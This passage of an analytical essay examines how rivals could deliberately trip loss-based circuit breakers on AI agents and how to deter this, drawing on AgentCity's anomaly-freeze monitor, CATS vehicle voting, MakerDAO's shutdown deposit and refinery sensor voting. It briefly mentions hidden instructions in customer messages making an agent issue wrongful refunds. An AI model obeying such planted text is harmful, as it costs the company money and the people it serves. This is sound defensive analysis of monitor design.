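The rival breaks even at a threshold of $3,200, so the company would need a slightly higher one to deter it. This would cost about $24 a day more than the $700 threshold. Each attack costs the company $3,500, so the higher threshold is worth paying for only if the company would otherwise expect an attack at least once every five months or so.

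Even a $3,200 threshold isn't quite safe. On about one day in 80, ordinary losses reach $440, and the rival would then have to spend only $1,380 to trip the breaker. A rival that can tell when the agent's losses are high can wait for such a day. If the rival could also keep the refunds, the attack would pay for itself before the halt began, so no threshold would deter it.

The threshold affects only what the attack costs, so the company can also try to reduce the rival's gain or raise its expected penalty.

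### Making the halt less valuable

After a trip, the agent could keep answering questions and paying refunds of up to $30, while larger refunds wait for an employee. If this saves 80% of the sales that a full halt would lose, the rival's gain falls to $300. At a threshold of $700, the rival would still profit from the attack, but only by $50. A threshold just above $800 would make the attack unprofitable and cost the company only about 30 cents a day more.

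The company could easily undo this benefit by recalculating its threshold. If the milder halt cost $600 instead of $3,000, false trips would matter less, and a company that ignored attackers in its calculation would set the threshold at about $600. The attack would then cost $200 and be profitable again. Keeping the threshold just above $800 would cost the company about $1.35 a day more than setting it at $600.

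The drawback of the reduced mode is that a fault in small refunds can continue. If a tenth of the wrongly refunded money went out in payments under $30, the agent would keep losing money at a tenth of the original rate until somebody found the fault.

A shorter halt also reduces the rival's gain. If its extra sales build up evenly over 24 hours, a halt of less than four hours earns it less than the $250 it spent. An employee on call who could check and restart the agent within four hours would therefore deter this rival at the original threshold. This wouldn't deter someone who needs the agent offline for only ten minutes, such as a competing bidder at the end of an auction. An employee in a hurry may also restart a faulty agent.

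### Limits for each customer

Narrowing a breaker's scope can remove the gain from tripping it. Suppose each customer has a limit of $100 a day in wrongful refunds, after which an employee handles that customer's claims. A rival with one account could then stop only its own automated refunds, which gains it nothing.

The company still needs the $700 limit on total losses, because a misread policy could cause losses of a few dollars on each of thousands of customers. The rival can reach that limit by spreading its $500 over five accounts. If an account costs $5 to set up, the attack costs $275 instead of $250. To deter the rival, each account would have to cost about $250.

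*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for governing agents that belong to different owners, with its rules written into programs on a public blockchain. Each agent has to lock up a stake of 1,000 units to register, so creating 50 fake agents would require locking up 50,000. But an agent that leaves voluntarily gets its stake back. At 5% annual interest, tying up 50,000 units for a month costs only about 200 in lost interest. The stake is therefore a strong deterrent only if the owner expects to get caught and lose it.

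For the refund agent, an identity check could work the same way by making the rival easier to trace. If the rival expected a 5% chance of having to pay $25,000 in damages, its expected penalty would be $1,250. That penalty and the $250 it spends on refunds would together cancel out the gain without any change to the threshold. The company could limit the inconvenience by checking only new customers who want an immediate refund, but a rival could then avoid the check by paying established customers to make false claims.

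### Leaving out losses that outsiders cause

The breaker exists to catch faults in the agent, so the company could count only the losses those faults cause. It would count a refund that the agent issued because it misread the policy, but not one issued because of a forged receipt that an employee would also have accepted.

This helps only if the company recognises most of the rival's claims. If it excludes 80% of them, the rival has to cause $2,500 of wrongful refunds to add $500 to the count. That costs the rival $1,250 and still leaves a $250 profit, while the company loses $2,000 more in refunds than it would have without the exclusion. The attack loses money only if the company excludes more than five-sixths of the losses the rival causes.

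The excluded losses therefore need their own limit. When they reach it, the company could, for example, send all claims with paper receipts to an employee and let the agent continue its other work.

It's often unclear whose decision caused a loss. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions and the agent obeys them, the outsider provoked the loss, but the agent also has a weakness that the company needs to fix. Ruan and Zhang sort the faults in their system into software, agent behaviour and task specification faults, with no separate category for faults that an outsider provoked. Operators also have a reason to blame outsiders too often, since every loss they exclude makes a halt less likely.

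### Hiding the threshold

A secret threshold seems likely to make an attack harder to plan. Suppose the company picks a new threshold at random each day, between $500 and $900. A rival that has to prepare all its claims in advance must be ready to cause $700 of losses to be sure of a halt, at a cost of $350 instead of $250.

But a rival that can see whether the agent is still working doesn't need to know the threshold, because it can keep adding losses until the agent stops. The average threshold is still $700, so the average attack still costs $250. The company's expected cost rises from $7.90 to about $9.60 a day, mainly because the low thresholds cause more false trips.

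If the threshold is secret but fixed, the rival can work it out from the first halt. Secrecy is more useful against someone who needs a halt at a precise moment, because they can't tell how close the agent is to stopping. Secrecy also makes the breaker harder to audit. A customer who loses service when losses reach $540 can't tell whether the company followed its rule or invented a reason afterwards. To address this, the company could seal a record of each day's threshold in the morning and open it for the auditor later. AgentCity couldn't hide its thresholds this way without giving up one of its main aims, that anyone can read the rules.

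### How AgentCity tries to prevent forced stops

Ruan and Zhang discuss how an attacker could exploit AgentCity's automatic stop. A monitor freezes an agent when its output differs too much from its recent work, or when it makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task. Three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole mission, a joint project involving several agents, until people review it. (Elsewhere the paper gives the rule as more than three.) Someone who could provoke three harmless-looking anomalies over 19 minutes could therefore stop any mission. The monitor counts anomalies instead of money, but it creates the same incentive to trip it deliberately as a loss threshold does.

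The first of the paper's three remedies is to require more freezes for agents with a good reputation, which AgentCity scores from 0 to 1,000:

freezes needed = 3 + (3 × reputation ÷ 1,000, rounded down)

For an agent with a reputation of 900, the second term is 2.7, which rounds down to 2, so it takes five freezes to stop the mission. A newly registered agent starts at 500, so four freezes stop its mission. Only a perfect score of 1,000 raises the number to six.

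Requiring five freezes instead of three raises the cost of the attack by two-thirds, from $150 to $250 if each freeze costs the attacker $50 to provoke. To deter someone who would gain $1,500, each of the five freezes would have to cost more than $300. An attacker with a choice could also target a newer agent.

Repeated attacks could also wear down a good reputation. When a reviewer decides that a freeze was justified but correctable, the agent loses 20 points. Twelve such decisions would take an agent from 900 to 660, and it would then need only four freezes.

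The second remedy is to double the counting window each time people clear a stop. This would make it easier for an attacker to stop the mission repeatedly, as the table shows for an agent that needs five freezes, although Ruan and Zhang expect it to prevent such attacks.

| Stops already cleared | Counting window | Rate of freezes that stops the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes | 15 an hour |
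| 1 | 40 minutes | 7.5 an hour |
| 2 | 80 minutes | 3.75 an hour |

A longer window never makes the next stop harder to cause, because any five freezes that fall within 20 minutes also fall within 40. It also lets the attacker spread the anomalies out, which makes them look more natural.

False trips would also become more common. Ruan and Zhang assume that the monitor wrongly flags 2.28% of normal outputs. If agents with a reputation of 900 produce 60 outputs every 20 minutes and false flags are independent, the chance of five or more false flags is about 1% in a 20-minute window and 14% in a 40-minute one. To make repeat attacks harder, AgentCity would have to shorten the window, or more than double the number of freezes required whenever it doubled the window.

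The third remedy lets reviewers cancel false alarms so that they no longer count toward a stop. This prevents a stop only if the reviewers act before the last freeze. With five freezes in 20 minutes, they have about four minutes for each. They may also find that the freezes were justified, because planted text can make an agent actually behave strangely.

Ruan and Zhang add that the system's permanent log would make the source of the anomalies traceable. A log can show which message caused a freeze, but not necessarily who wrote it. Ruan and Zhang support all these remedies with analysis and leave the measurements to a planned experiment.

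### Making false accusers wait

In a network of self-driving cars, a better way to lengthen a time limit is to apply it to the accuser. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for cars that share sensor data so that one car can see round another. Each car compares the data it receives with its own sensor readings and votes for or against the sender. A car that gets negative votes in two separate 20-second windows loses access to the network, at first for about a week.

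Two malicious cars could therefore get an honest car banned. To limit this, the system stops a car that casts a negative vote from casting another against any car for a set period longer than the ban. Suppose attackers control 100 cars, the ban lasts seven days and the wait between votes is 14. The attackers can ban 50 cars at once, but all 50 are back on the network a week before the attackers can vote again.

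This stops working if the ban gets longer but the voters' wait does not. Each new ban on a car is longer than the last, because the system treats previously banned cars as less trustworthy. If an honest car's second ban lasted 14 days and its third 28, attackers could soon ban cars faster than the cars returned. Asavisanu and colleagues therefore also lengthen the voters' wait when the same car receives further negative votes in quick succession.

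A simulation tested this with a fixed group of cars, where all the malicious cars worked together with perfect timing. When both periods grew, banned cars returned to service faster than the attackers could ban them. The results were almost the same whether 5% or 50% of the cars were malicious.

The method depends on identities that are hard to replace. Each car's digital key is stored in tamper-proof hardware and vouched for by the manufacturer, so an attacker who wants another vote needs another car. A company could similarly stop counting losses from a customer whose claims had contributed to a false halt, but the customer could open a new account. This approach would work better for a company whose agent deals with a few dozen known suppliers.

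Making accusers wait before they can report again also blocks honest reports, because a car that has just reported one broken sensor can't report the next one it meets. Asavisanu and colleagues therefore choose a wait short enough that there is a 99% chance that at least one of a misbehaving car's neighbours can still vote.

### A deposit that nobody gets back

MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency lending system now called Sky, used to charge people for shutting it down. Holders of its voting token, MKR, could trigger an emergency shutdown by depositing enough tokens. The shutdown was meant to let a minority stop a malicious majority or to prevent thieves from exploiting a serious bug. MakerDAO's *ESM*, the shutdown module's documentation, warns that depositors permanently lose their tokens, even if too few are deposited to trigger a shutdown.

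The required deposit rose over time. MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* gives an early figure of 50,000 MKR. In May 2022, token holders voted on MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022), which increased the deposit from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR.

A research note from that year, *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, calculated whether anyone could profit from a shutdown. The attacker would borrow MKR and sell it, trigger the shutdown, then buy the tokens back after the price fell. With MKR at $1,500, the deposit would cost $225 million. The attacker could borrow at most 110,000 MKR, and if the price fell to $75, each would bring a profit of $1,425:

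110,000 × $1,425 = $156.75 million

The attacker would therefore lose about $68 million. At the previous threshold of 100,000 MKR, the same calculation gives a profit of almost $7 million. Both estimates favour the attacker, because they ignore interest and assume that large trades don't move the price. If the price fell by half instead of 95%, the gain would be only $82.5 million.

The deposit has an advantage over a threshold in dollars because the attacker's cost and gain both rise and fall with the price of MKR. The break-even deposit therefore depends only on how many tokens people can borrow and the percentage by which the price falls. For a 95% fall, it is 104,500 MKR.

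According to the note, the deposit wouldn't deter some attackers. A government might not care about the cost, and someone could profit by betting against other cryptocurrencies as well.

A more serious problem is that the deposit discourages honest people. A token holder who finds a critical bug would usually do better by selling their MKR than by giving it up to trigger a shutdown. An attacker can recover some of the deposit by betting on a price fall, but a rescuer can only hope other holders will vote to repay them. A rescuer with too few tokens also risks the majority seeing the deposit and disabling the module before anyone else joins in.

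The note suggested that MakerDAO might consider switching the module off. Three years later, Sky (2025) proposed doing so by setting the required deposit to infinity, and Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* now describes the module as deprecated. The proposal was part of a move to a new voting token and mentions no attack, so it isn't evidence that the deposit failed as a deterrent.

The refund company could ask for a deposit with each claim and keep it only if the claim proved false. At $80 a refund, the rival needs about seven false claims to trip the breaker, so each deposit would have to be about $180 to deter the rival. Few honest customers would risk $180 to get $80 back, especially if the company that kept the deposit also judged the claim.

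### Waiting for a second signal

Oil refineries and chemical plants face a similar trade-off between stopping too easily and stopping too late. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, note that a false activation can halt production, strain equipment and create hazards during the restart. Engineers therefore often install several sensors and let them vote on whether to shut down (the refining trade magazine PTQ, 2024, gives an example).

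| Sensors that must agree | False trips a year | Chance of failing to trip when needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.02 | 0.00013 |
| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

Requiring two sensors to agree before the breaker trips almost eliminates false trips but doubles the chance of missing a real emergency. If the breaker instead trips when any two of three sensors agree, both errors are far rarer than with a single sensor.

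These figures apply only if the sensors fail independently, and an attacker can prevent that by fooling several at once. AgentCity freezes an agent for unusual output only if two scoring models from different companies agree. This protects against a fault in one model, but both models read the same text, so text that one scores as unusual will probably get a similar score from the other.

The refund agent's second signal would be better if the rival couldn't influence it. When losses reach $700, the company could give a fresh copy of the agent 50 old claims with known answers. If the agent has started misreading the policy, the copy should get some wrong. If the losses come from a rival's false claims, the copy should answer the old claims as accurately as before, and the company can leave the agent running while an employee looks at the new claims.

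The test will miss some faults, such as one that affects only a new product. The company can cover these with a second threshold just above $3,200, at which the breaker trips whatever the result of the test. If the test detects 90% of faults, the expected daily cost of faults is:

1% × (90% × $700 + 10% × $3,200) = $9.50

False trips add almost nothing to the cost. The rival would have to spend more than $1,500 to force a halt on an average day, as with a single high threshold, but the company pays less than a third of the $32. The saving depends on how many faults the test detects. If it detected only half, the cost would be about $19.50.

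The company also has to decide what happens if the second signal never arrives. Outsiders can plant text that makes a guardrail reason for minutes, so one that reads customers' messages would be a poor choice. The old claims don't have this weakness, but a fresh copy of the agent may lack the saved history that caused the fault.

### Strict for some harms, tolerant for others

Most measures that make a halt harder to force can also delay one that the operator needs. Asavisanu and colleagues measured this by varying how many cars had to vote against a sender before the others temporarily ignored its data. In a simulation where 5% of the cars misbehaved, 0.027% of bad messages got through when one vote was enough, 0.055% with two votes and 0.087% with three. The second vote slightly reduced the share of good messages that cars rejected, from 0.692% to 0.679%, and the third brought no further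 improvement. Nobody was conspiring to exclude honest cars in this test, so it is better evidence of how many more bad messages extra votes let through than of how well they protect against an attack.

A delay is acceptable only if the operator can make good the loss. Wrongful refunds cost money that the company can budget for and sometimes recover. It can afford to let the agent lose $3,200 on rare occasions if this keeps a rival from spending $250 to shut down the whole service.

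If the agent may be about to delete the only copy of the customer records, either of two warning signs should be enough to stop it, even though this doubles the number of false trips. The breaker can remove the agent's permission to delete and leave everything else running. A rival could probably trip this breaker easily, but it would gain nothing by making the company wait a day to delete some records.

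Choosing between a strict and a tolerant breaker is hardest when a halt could do irreversible harm, as it might for an agent that dispatches ambulances. A strict breaker would let an outsider cut off emergency help, and a tolerant one could leave a faulty agent sending crews to the wrong address. Such an agent needs a human dispatcher or a simpler program ready to take over at once, so that dispatching continues when the agent is halted.
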